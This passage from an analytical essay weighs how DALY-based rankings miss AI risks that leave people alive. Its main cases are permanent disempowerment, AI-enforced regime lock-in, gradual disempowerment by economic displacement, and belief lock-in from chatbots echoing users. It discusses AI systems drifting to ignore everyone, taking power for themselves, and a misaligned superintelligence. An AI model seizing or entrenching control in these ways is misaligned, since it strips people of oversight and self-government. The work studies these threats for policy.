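Counting only people alive now also leaves out more of an extinction's victims the later it happens. A child born today will be 124 in 2150, so an extinction that year would kill nobody now alive, and a strict version of this view would give it no weight.

### Harms that start later

The economic argument is based on what living people would pay to avoid an early death, so it does not cover a virus that makes everyone sterile, which would end humanity without killing anyone. Such a virus would not be a global catastrophe by Shulman and Thornley's definition. Living people would surely pay something to keep the ability to have children, but that is a different calculation and would probably give a much smaller number.

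Lock-ins can be even harder to include. Suppose that in 2060 a world government gives AI systems permanent control of the schools and courts, under rules that apply only to people born in 2130 or later. Those people must live where the systems put them and do the work the systems assign. They have good medical care and live to 90, so none of them dies early. Hardly anyone alive today will still be alive in 2130, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay much to prevent this. Even if the rules did kill people, standard discounting would give their deaths very little weight. At 7 per cent a year, a death 130 years from now counts for about 1/6,600 of a death today.

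Shulman and Thornley have a partial answer. They argue that governments should fund "pure longtermist goods" to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them for moral reasons. These goods do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans would each give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The same principle could cover safeguards against a distant lock-in. But $1.65 billion is about 4 per cent of the yearly cost of their main programme, and nobody knows whether people would pay even that to protect the freedom of strangers born after 2130. Schubert and colleagues asked only about catastrophes that kill or sterilise.

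The lock-in can leave the number of people unchanged, so the question is whether later generations can be worse off in a way that matters if they would not have existed otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, there is no loss, because a takeover of the world's schools and courts would change who met whom and therefore who was born. On Parfit's No-Difference view, or on the version of the person-affecting view that matches counterparts, the loss is as bad as if the same people would otherwise have been free. Someone who is unmoved by the quadrillions of missing life-years can still hold either of these views and regard the lock-in as a disaster. Campbell's three reasons all concern health, so none of them covers this loss.

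Spending to protect living people would still prevent some lock-ins as a side effect. Shulman and Thornley argue that the best ways of saving lives soon are often also the best ways of protecting the long-term future, and they list AI safety research among them. Research that keeps powerful AI systems under human control would make both mass deaths and a permanent takeover by machines less likely. It would do much less to stop a dictator whose AI systems obey him.

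## How likely lasting harm without mass death is

A ranking of risks by deaths and DALYs loses little by leaving out an outcome that will almost certainly never happen, or one that people could reverse within a few years. Officials can ignore permanent disempowerment if its chance of happening this century is one in a million, but if the chance is 5 per cent, the ranking may omit a bigger threat than extinction.

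People who agree about the ethics can still disagree about whether the gap in the DALY count matters, because they disagree about why governments and firms treat people tolerably well today, whether that would continue if machines did the work, and whether any political order could last forever.

### States and firms that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people both because people can make demands as voters and customers and because institutions need human labour and cooperation to function. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In their account of gradual disempowerment, AI could slowly remove it without any system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

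The process would begin with jobs. A human expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that insist on human checks for every decision fall behind firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the effect on pay with a simple model in which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages would therefore not prove that workers were safe. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which gives employers more reason to use machines.

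Governments would then depend less on their citizens for taxes. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments had to invest in schools and the rule of law, became democracies about two generations later. Oil states often remain autocratic. Their governments need little from their citizens, who take less part in politics, and can use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

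The comparison with oil states doesn't show that democracies would collapse. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many countries would already be democracies when they started earning money from AI. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and depends on their work, and a state with enough AI might do neither.

Citizens' consent matters most in a crisis. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to shoot or can stand aside while a crowd storms the palace. Automated weapons would follow orders, and automated surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it started.

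Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another, such as the state to restrain firms or voters to restrain the state, often just moves the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer need jobs to eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If the government protected people from manipulative AI-made media, it would gain control over what they could read.

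This argument explains how a country could drift into dependence on AI over forty years without anybody choosing it, but not how likely that is. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. If the argument has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these numbers, though the claim that the steps reinforce each other is a reason to prefer the higher one.

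### If the drift ends in deaths

People might stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy was rich. AI-run firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials because they could use these resources more profitably. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were nearly free. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, even if nobody intended it.

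If they are right, the disempowerment would eventually show up in a count of deaths, but probably too late to help. Suppose people lose effective control in 2060 and live comfortably on a state income for fifty years. Food prices then rise, and hunger kills one billion of the world's ten billion people during the 2110s. Health statistics would look excellent until that decade, long after the last chance to change course.

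A forecast made today could include those deaths only if it ended after 2100, when the Lancet Commission's count stops. Even then, if the deaths were spread evenly over the decade, only about 5 per cent of people would die in any five-year period, too few to count as a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

Replacing all workers with AI would not by itself cause mass death. An economy productive enough to replace everyone could probably feed them all with a small part of its output. People who owned farmland or had a legal right to an income would not need wages to eat. They would starve only if the state stopped protecting their property or paying them. A government that doesn't need its people has less reason to keep paying them, but some oil states support their citizens generously.

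A lasting catastrophe in which people live comfortably is therefore at least as plausible as one that kills them, and a count of deaths and DALYs would never capture it, no matter how many years the count covered.

### Whether people would stand by

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. In these stories, each change makes the next one worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies also push back, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that people would fail to reflect on what was happening to them. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of treating technology as a force that develops by its own logic and determines how society changes.

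The expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before anyone had built such a system, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. Similarly, a bank with sound accounts can fail because depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide whether to walk through.

Being able to opt out of AI is less reassuring if anyone who does so goes bankrupt or loses a war. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice the problem and coordinate, and replied that competition would punish those who held back. But governments have sometimes agreed to give up useful technologies despite competition, including chemical weapons and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

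A lot depends on when people resist. Strikes and tax revolts work while firms and governments still need workers and taxpayers, which is also when people have least reason to feel powerless. If wages do rise before they collapse, the best time to resist would be while people are growing more prosperous, when it is hard to organise a mass movement.

Resistance might also be violent. Jedlička thinks the gradual stories give too little weight to the possibility of major social conflict as AI spreads. A civil war over automation would kill people, so DALYs would record it. If he is right, a peaceful, gradual loss of power is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but some of that probability shifts to war rather than to good outcomes. He also includes lock-in among the social mechanisms that could shape the future. His paper is a good reason to expect more varied outcomes, but it isn't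 evidence that resistance would succeed.

### Could an order last for ever?

Rulers have often meant their regimes to be permanent, and most have failed. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted 12 years, the Soviet Union 69, and apartheid in South Africa 46. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance, it must cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent, one-fourteenth of that level. Anyone who expects AI to make a regime permanent has to explain how it would remove the usual causes of collapse.

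Some dictatorships end or change because rulers die and their successors want something else. General Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections within two years. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet system and then transformed it. Others end because the people who enforce the rules stop doing so, as the Romanian army did in 1989, or because foreign armies defeat them, as happened to Hitler's Reich.

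Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could make it feasible to avoid these failures. The founders of a regime could write down their aims in great detail and store digital copies in many places. AI systems could repair a corrupted copy by comparing it with the others. In new situations, they could consult an AI that could state exactly what the founders had meant, whereas later judges read a human constitution in the light of their own values.

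AI could also enforce the regime's rule. An AI police force would not get tired or take bribes, and if every officer had the same fixed goals, none would sympathise with rebels. The systems could run for centuries or pass their goals on exactly to their replacements, so the regime would never have to win over a new generation of officials. Human children might still grow up hating the regime, but they would have no way to gain power within it.

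These mechanisms would not stop a foreign army, so the regime would also have to be dominant enough to have no serious rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, and they claim only that such an institution could last for millions of years or more, not that anyone is likely to build one. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel.

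The argument also assumes that engineers will learn how to give AI systems goals that stay fixed. If they can't, a dictator's instructions may drift over the centuries, much as a church's doctrines do. That would make a permanent dictatorship less likely, but the systems might also drift into ignoring everybody, including the dictator. Reducing one danger can therefore increase the other, because the more reliably AI systems obey, the easier it is for a ruler to make an order permanent and the less likely the systems are to take power for themselves.

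Every fallen regime relied on human officials and soldiers, so the record of their failures is weaker evidence than it looks about how long a regime could last without them. But the case for permanence has no track record, and clever plans for lasting institutions have usually failed in ways their designers did not foresee. A reasonable person could put the chance of a thousand-year lock-in at a few per cent or at a tiny fraction of 1 per cent.

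### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Beliefs could also become hard to change even without a dictator. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models might cause this. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer, the models repeat people's beliefs back to them, and users' reactions shape later models. Users who take a model for an independent source then treat their own repeated opinions as further evidence.

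In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everybody takes a new measurement, which contains some error, and tells the AI what they now believe. The AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. It gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its announcement a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If *N* is the number of people plus the AI, everyone is certain to miss the truth when

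(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it eventually when the product is 1 or less.

New measurements add the same amount of evidence in every round, but above the threshold, recycled confidence multiplies. New evidence eventually has almost no effect, and people stay close to wherever the early errors put them. When Qiu and colleagues set the product at 1.1, all 15 runs of the model settled on a wrong answer, while at 0.9 the runs converged on the right one.

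With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for beliefs to lock in. With many millions of chatbot users, much lower weights could be enough, but only if the total weight that the AI gives to all its users, (*N* − 1) × λ₁, grew with their number. If developers kept that total at 1 however many users they had, beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues mention that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The model also leaves out conversations between people.

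Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with written opinions. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with views taken from an online debating forum, and an expert they consulted. The expert got its opinions from the group. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court when she was ill. The simulated people began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held much the same view. But they had instructions about how far to trust the expert, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real people would trust one.

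The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The range of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and the drops lasted. In some cases, though, the range grew over time, perhaps because people were discovering new uses. The drops fit the hypothesis, but what people type to a chatbot is only loosely related to what they believe. Even a real narrowing of beliefs would be far from irreversible, so the study is better evidence that AI can narrow a debate than that it can do so permanently.

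### What AI researchers were asked

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about catastrophe in several surveys. Its *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked participants how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some participants saw a version about people's inability to control advanced AI, and others saw a version limited to the next hundred years. All three versions combined extinction and disempowerment. Depending on the version, 41.2 to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a probability above 10 per cent.

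The 1,321 researchers who answered the general version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares these figures with its own survey of an audience at Harvard, whose median answer to a slightly different question before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its answers mainly show how much the result depends on who is asked.

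AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

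The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, so a couple of dozen lower answers would have pulled the combined median below 10. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

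The answers also depend on wording. Researchers in the same survey estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They estimated the same chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation by 2098, and it is hard to see how both estimates can be right. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 edition framed the catastrophe question. AI Impacts also thinks its latest sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

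The question is hard to use in a health ranking mainly because it combines two outcomes with very different DALY counts. Suppose one researcher thinks extinction has a 9 per cent chance and permanent disempowerment 1 per cent, while a colleague thinks the reverse. Both answer 10 per cent. If a sudden extinction causes the loss of 400 billion DALYs, the first researcher's estimates imply an expected burden of 36 billion and the second's only 4 billion. The second figure leaves out disempowerment, which makes up nine tenths of the danger that researcher sees.

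AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI a median probability of 3 per cent. Subtracting that from the 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment leaves 7 per cent, but this is not a reliable estimate for disempowerment alone. Different people answered different questions more than two years apart, and the difference between two medians need not match what anyone in either group believes.

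The word "similarly" is also a problem, because it seems to restrict the question to disempowerment about as bad as extinction. People disagree about how bad it is to lose control of a society that still treats everyone well. Two researchers who both expect a kind and permanent AI government could therefore give different probabilities in the survey because their values differ. One might consider that future a modest loss and leave it out, while the other might consider it about as bad as extinction and include it.

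### Evidence about losing control

Other results from the latest AI Impacts survey suggest that researchers worry about more than death. Between 69 and 72 per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. About as many were this concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46 per cent were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. However, these figures measure concern rather than probability, and a ruler's control might last a decade without being permanent.

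In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 specialists came closer to estimating the chance of a catastrophe that need not kill anyone. They rated risks on a severity scale that covered harm to rights, democracy and wellbeing as well as physical damage and financial loss. They rated the risks anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could see their colleagues' reasoning and revise their answers.

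IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel thought the centralisation of power, one of the 24 risks, had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. Experts could therefore give the same answer whether they expected a financial loss of that size or the end of democracy, and they didn't have to expect the damage to last.

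The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts a narrower question about authoritarian government, without mentioning deaths. Among the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes China and Russia as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same.

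These experts evidently think that rapid AI progress could damage self-government. But a forecast for 2040 is weak evidence of whether the damage would be permanent, because many countries have lost democracy and regained it. The forecast is also about rule by humans, so it is more relevant to a dictator permanently entrenching his power than to an AI takeover.

### A question that separates the outcomes

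On this evidence, it would be unreasonable to treat the chance of lasting disempowerment as zero or to use the 10 per cent from the AI Impacts survey as an estimate of it. A usable estimate requires a question about disempowerment that leaves people alive. Disempowerment is harder to define than extinction, but Sienicki and Sienicki's test of whether people could realistically regain control is a start.

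A survey could ask for the probability that, by 2100, most people will live under AI systems or rulers that no election, strike, court or uprising could remove within ten years. The scenario would also require the world's population to be at least 90 per cent of what it was a decade earlier. Respondents could give separate probabilities for AI systems holding this power and for a few people holding it. The question does not ask how bad the outcome would be, so researchers who disagree about whether a wise AI government would be welcome could still give the same answer.

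Two follow-up questions would cover reversibility and delayed deaths: how likely people are to regain control within the next hundred years and, if they don't, how likely it is that more than 10 per cent of them would die as a result during that time. If a researcher answered 6 per cent to the main question, one half to the first follow-up and one third to the second, her answers would imply a 2 per cent chance of a century of disempowerment without mass death.

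Nobody alive today is likely to learn whether she was right. But forecasters could also predict things that will be known within a few years, such as the share of economic output that AI produces or of major corporate decisions that it makes, both of which Kulveit and colleagues propose to track. Those forecasts would at least show who understands the early steps of the argument, though someone who predicts the 2030s well may still be wrong about the 2130s.

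## How the ranking changes with each way of counting

Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance this century of causing "extinction or disempowerment", which the AI Impacts surveys treat as one outcome. Nobody knows the real split, so suppose that extinction accounts for 1 percentage point and permanent disempowerment without deaths for the other 4. Extinction would kill 8 billion people with an average of 50 reference years left, causing 400 billion DALYs. A health ministry is comparing AI with another threat whose expected burden is 10 billion DALYs, roughly the Lancet Commission's figure for obesity. These illustrative numbers stay the same below while the way of counting changes.

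### From 4 billion to 20 billion DALYs

If the ministry counts only health loss, disempowerment adds nothing to AI's expected burden, which is 1 per cent of 400 billion DALYs, or 4 billion. AI then ranks below the rival.

Multiplying the whole 5 per cent by 400 billion would overstate the toll, because 4 of the 5 percentage points belong to a scenario in which, by assumption, nobody dies. The result, 20 billion DALYs, would move AI above the rival, but four fifths of it would come from 320 million expected deaths (4 per cent of 8 billion) that nobody forecast.

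The ministry could instead give disempowerment a DALY-equivalent. Let *w* be the weight of a year without any control over one's society. Allowing for some population growth, suppose 9 billion people live this way for 50 years, which makes 450 billion person-years. The expected burden is 0.04 × 450 billion × *w*, or 18*w* billion DALYs. Adding the 4 billion from extinction, AI ties with the rival when

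4 + 18*w* = 10, so *w* = 1/3, or about 0.33

This is close to the weight for tuberculosis, which Campbell gives as 0.331. At 0.331, the total for AI is 9.96 billion and AI ranks just below the rival. At 0.399, the weight for tuberculosis in people with HIV, the total is 11.2 billion and AI ranks above it. The ministry's ranking therefore depends on whether it rates living in perfect health under rulers nobody can remove as slightly better or slightly worse than having tuberculosis.

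No health survey has measured *w*, and the usual survey question, which of two people is healthier, would give it a value of zero. Researchers could instead use a time trade-off, asking people how many healthy years in a free society would be as good as 50 healthy years without any say in how society is run. An answer of 33 years and four months, which means giving up almost 17 years of life, would match the break-even weight. Some dissidents would surely give up more, and plenty of people would give up none. Researchers could average the answers, but the average would measure how much people value political control, not how healthy they are.

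The break-even weight also depends on how many years of disempowerment the ministry counts. The reference table fixes the number of years lost to a death, but permanent disempowerment has no natural end, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Counting 75 years instead of 50 lowers the break-even weight to 0.22, and counting 25 raises it to 0.67.

Better forecasts could make *w* matter less. If extinction accounted for 2 of the 5 percentage points, the break-even weight would be 0.15. At 2.5 points, AI would match the rival on deaths alone, even if the ministry placed no value on freedom.

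Scoring control separately avoids choosing *w* in advance. AI then has 4 billion DALYs and a 4 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, while the rival has 10 billion DALYs and no such chance. If the minister treats AI as the greater threat, she is implicitly valuing a guaranteed loss of control at 150 billion DALYs or more (the 6 billion difference divided by 0.04). That is a weight of at least one third for each of the 450 billion person-years.

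### Suffering minds and future people

Suppose that in a quarter of the disempowerment cases, a 1 per cent chance overall, AI systems also run two billion artificial minds that can suffer. These minds spend 50 years in extreme suffering, a state valued at −1, which is as far below being dead as full health is above it. DALYs leave these minds out. If the ministry counts them and extends the scale below death, each year a mind spends in that state is a loss of 2, and the expected burden for all the minds is 2 billion. This raises AI's total to 6 billion, still below the rival's.

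If the ministry gives ten times as much weight to the part below death, each year counts as a loss of 11 and the total reaches 15 billion. AI ties with the rival at a weight of five, or at a weight of eleven if the ministry thinks there is only an even chance that such minds could feel anything.

Adding future people changes the totals far more. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10¹⁶ future life-years, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) life-years. That is 10,000 times the rival's burden, so AI ranks first even if disempowerment is given no weight.

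The harder comparison is now between the two AI outcomes, disempowerment and extinction. If disempowerment is a permanent lock-in that destroys a fraction *f* of the future's value, its expected loss is 0.04 × *f* × 10¹⁶, or 400*f* trillion, which equals the expected loss from extinction when *f* is one quarter. Someone who thinks the locked-in society would be worth less than 75 per cent of the future it replaced should therefore worry more about the lock-in than about extinction.

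A shorter future reduces both losses by the same proportion, so that quarter stays the same, but it brings AI's burden closer to the rival's. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's example, extinction now would mean losing 5 trillion life-years. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 50 billion life-years, only five times the rival's burden.

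| Way of counting | Extinction (1%) | Disempowerment (4%) | Total for AI | AI's rank against the rival (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health loss only | 4 billion | 0 | 4 billion | Below |
| Whole 5% treated as extinction | 4 billion | 16 billion | 20 billion | Above |
| Disempowerment at *w* = 0.1 | 4 billion | 1.8 billion | 5.8 billion | Below |
| Disempowerment at *w* = 1/3 | 4 billion | 6 billion | 10 billion | Tied |
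| Disempowerment at *w* = 0.5 | 4 billion | 9 billion | 13 billion | Above |
| Control scored separately | 4 billion | 4% chance of losing control | No single total | Up to the minister |
| Suffering minds, no extra weight | 4 billion | 2 billion | 6 billion | Below |
| Suffering minds, tenfold weight | 4 billion | 11 billion | 15 billion | Above |
| Future people, lock-in costs nothing | 100 trillion | 0 | 100 trillion | Above |
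| Future people, lock-in destroys a quarter | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | Above |
| Future people, lock-in destroys half | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | 300 trillion | Above |

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety research with preparing for a worldwide collapse of industry, which an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack might cause. The preparations include backup radios and instructions for farming without machines. The paper measures losses as percentages of the long-term future's potential, which can include harms that kill no one. It suggests that a collapse could do lasting damage, for example, by making global totalitarianism more likely.

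David Denkenberger and colleagues ran the comparison with two sets of inputs. One came mostly from Denkenberger's own estimates and a poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference. The poll asked only how much of the future's potential a collapse would destroy, with present preparations and after about $30 million of further spending. The average answer for present preparations was 16 per cent, but the poll offered only broad ranges. Half the respondents chose "10% to 100%", and the researchers recorded all of them as saying 30 per cent, whether they meant 12 per cent or 95. Anders Sandberg supplied the other set, which put the average loss at 7 per cent.

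With the inputs from Denkenberger and the poll, they were about 88 per cent confident that the 30-millionth dollar spent on preparation would do more good than a further dollar of AI safety research, compared with about 50 per cent with Sandberg's inputs. The inputs also differed on how likely a collapse was and how much preparation would help, so the difference between the 16 and the 7 explains only part of the gap.

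For the next dollar spent, however, both sets gave a confidence of about 99 per cent. People had spent less than $100,000 directly on the preparations, compared with an assumed $3 billion on AI safety, and the calculation assumes that each further dollar does less good as spending grows. People who disagree about how much of the future is at stake can therefore still agree on which project to fund next, if one is much more neglected. The result calls for some caution because Denkenberger and colleagues work on industrial collapse themselves, though two of the four have also published on AI safety.

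### Choosing between AI projects

The way of counting also affects which AI research gets funded. Suppose a funder has three proposals that cost the same, and each would reduce a different danger by a tenth. The first concerns pandemics designed with AI's help. If there is a 1 per cent chance that such a pandemic kills a billion people, with 50 years lost per death, the expected burden is 500 million DALYs and the project would avert 50 million.

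Another proposal would make it harder for a small group to seize permanent power using AI. If it lowered the chance of disempowerment from 4 per cent to 3.6 per cent, it would avert no DALYs. The last proposal, which concerns the welfare of artificial minds, also averts none, even if it would spare two billion of them fifty years of agony. On a count of deaths and illness, the pandemic project ranks first by a wide margin.

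A very small weight changes that, because the project on concentrated power averts 1.8*w* billion DALY-equivalents and so matches the pandemic project at *w* = 0.028. This is about two and a half times the weight for infertility, and a twelfth of the weight at which AI as a whole tied with obesity. The project on artificial minds averts 200 million if such minds can suffer, even with no extra weight for agony. It would match the pandemic project if there were a one in four chance that they can. An official could reasonably decide that *w* is too small to affect how AI ranks against obesity, and still be wrong to ignore it when choosing between AI projects.

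The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that each project removes a tenth of its danger. Pandemic researchers can work on vaccines and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but nobody has shown that any research would make a permanent dictatorship a tenth less likely. If the project on concentrated power removed only a thousandth of the danger, it would avert at most 18 million DALY-equivalents, even at a weight of 1. A funder could then have a good reason to prefer the pandemic project, namely that it is more likely to work.

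Counting only deaths and illness is more dangerous when a safety measure saves lives by entrenching a ruler. Suppose a treaty gives one world authority control of all advanced computer chips, and the surveillance and police powers to enforce that control. The treaty halves the chance of extinction from AI, from 1 per cent to 0.5, but raises the chance of a permanent ruler from 4 per cent to 9, because whoever runs the authority would be very hard to remove.

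If the ministry counts only health loss, it finds that the treaty averts 2 billion DALYs, forty times as many as the pandemic project, and does no harm. If it gives disempowerment a weight *w*, the treaty also adds 22.5*w* billion DALYs, so it does more harm than good when *w* exceeds 0.09. If the ministry counts future people, the treaty does more harm than good when permanent rule would destroy more than a tenth of the future's value.

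### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. He asks when humanity should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He counts only the life-years of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal without treatment.

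Without superintelligence, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching when

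(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

DALYs would give a very different answer, because they count years lost only up to a reference age. If the average person has 50 reference years left, a successful launch can be worth at most 50 years to them, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/50, or 20 per cent. Counting the illness people would otherwise suffer would raise this limit somewhat. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to life, and elsewhere discounts future years at 3 per cent.

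His calculation has a term for quality of life, which he uses mainly to represent improvements, but it can also represent a loss of control. The right-hand column below is based on the assumptions that the survivors live permanently under AI rule and that *w* is one third, so each of their years counts for two thirds of a free year.

| How years of life count | Highest acceptable extinction risk, people keep control | Same, AI rules permanently |
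|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |
| All 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 16% |
| 20 extra years of life | 33% | 0% |
| Years up to the DALY reference age | 20% | Never worth launching |

In the top row, the length of life matters so much that losing control to AI hardly affects the answer. Even if a year under AI rule were worth only a tenth as much as a free one, people would gain from launching at any extinction risk below 71 per cent. In the other rows, the same loss of control greatly reduces the acceptable risk or rules out launching altogether.

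Bostrom's risk figure refers only to extinction. He notes that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with theirs, so the highest tolerable chance of building one could be "plausibly as high as 100%". A system that took power permanently and kept everyone healthy for centuries would count as a success. He adds in a footnote that the risk could instead mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill half of all people would then be as good as one with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares about future generations would see an enormous difference, because the four billion survivors of the first launch could have descendants.

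### What it costs to wait

Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research lowers the risk but people keep dying. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula says to launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes a little over nine years.

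To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. Under the formula, today's death rate would justify waiting until the risk is about 6 per cent, although the right threshold would rise as people now alive grew older.

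Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gets lower numbers because the model ignores ordinary deaths and the only harm from waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.3 per cent a year and research again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is just under 3 per cent. Binder was surprised that it could be rational for humanity to accept even risks of a few per cent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept larger ones.

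If the count includes 10¹⁶ future life-years, a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 100 trillion life-years in expectation. Even if everyone now alive died before the launch and each missed out on 1,400 years of life, the loss would be only about 11 trillion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely and future generations counted. In his 2026 paper, he leaves future generations and digital minds to later work.

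He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment, rather than launch as soon as they can. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a strong system of control that makes the future more totalitarian, but his calculations don't include that danger.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people generally have more to gain from an early launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people may have different beliefs about the risk and may care about more than their own lifespan.

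### The case for an openly partial number

The best defence of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which also applies to a count of health loss, is that a number that openly leaves things out may be safer than one that includes them at an invented weight. In a note introducing the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a full judgement would need other important factors. In the discussion of the paper, a critic pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that people do have such preferences, but that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to analyse one part at a time.

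The partial number's advantage for the health ministry is that 4 billion DALYs is a minimum for AI's total harm on the assumed probabilities, as long as disempowerment isn't good for people. If the minimum were 12 billion, AI would rank above the rival whatever *w* was. An invented weight could be too high or too low, and readers of a published total of 10 billion can't tell that 6 billion of it is a judgement about politics. Interested parties would also have a reason to argue over the weight, because the total is about 4.2 billion at 0.01 and 20.2 billion at 0.9.

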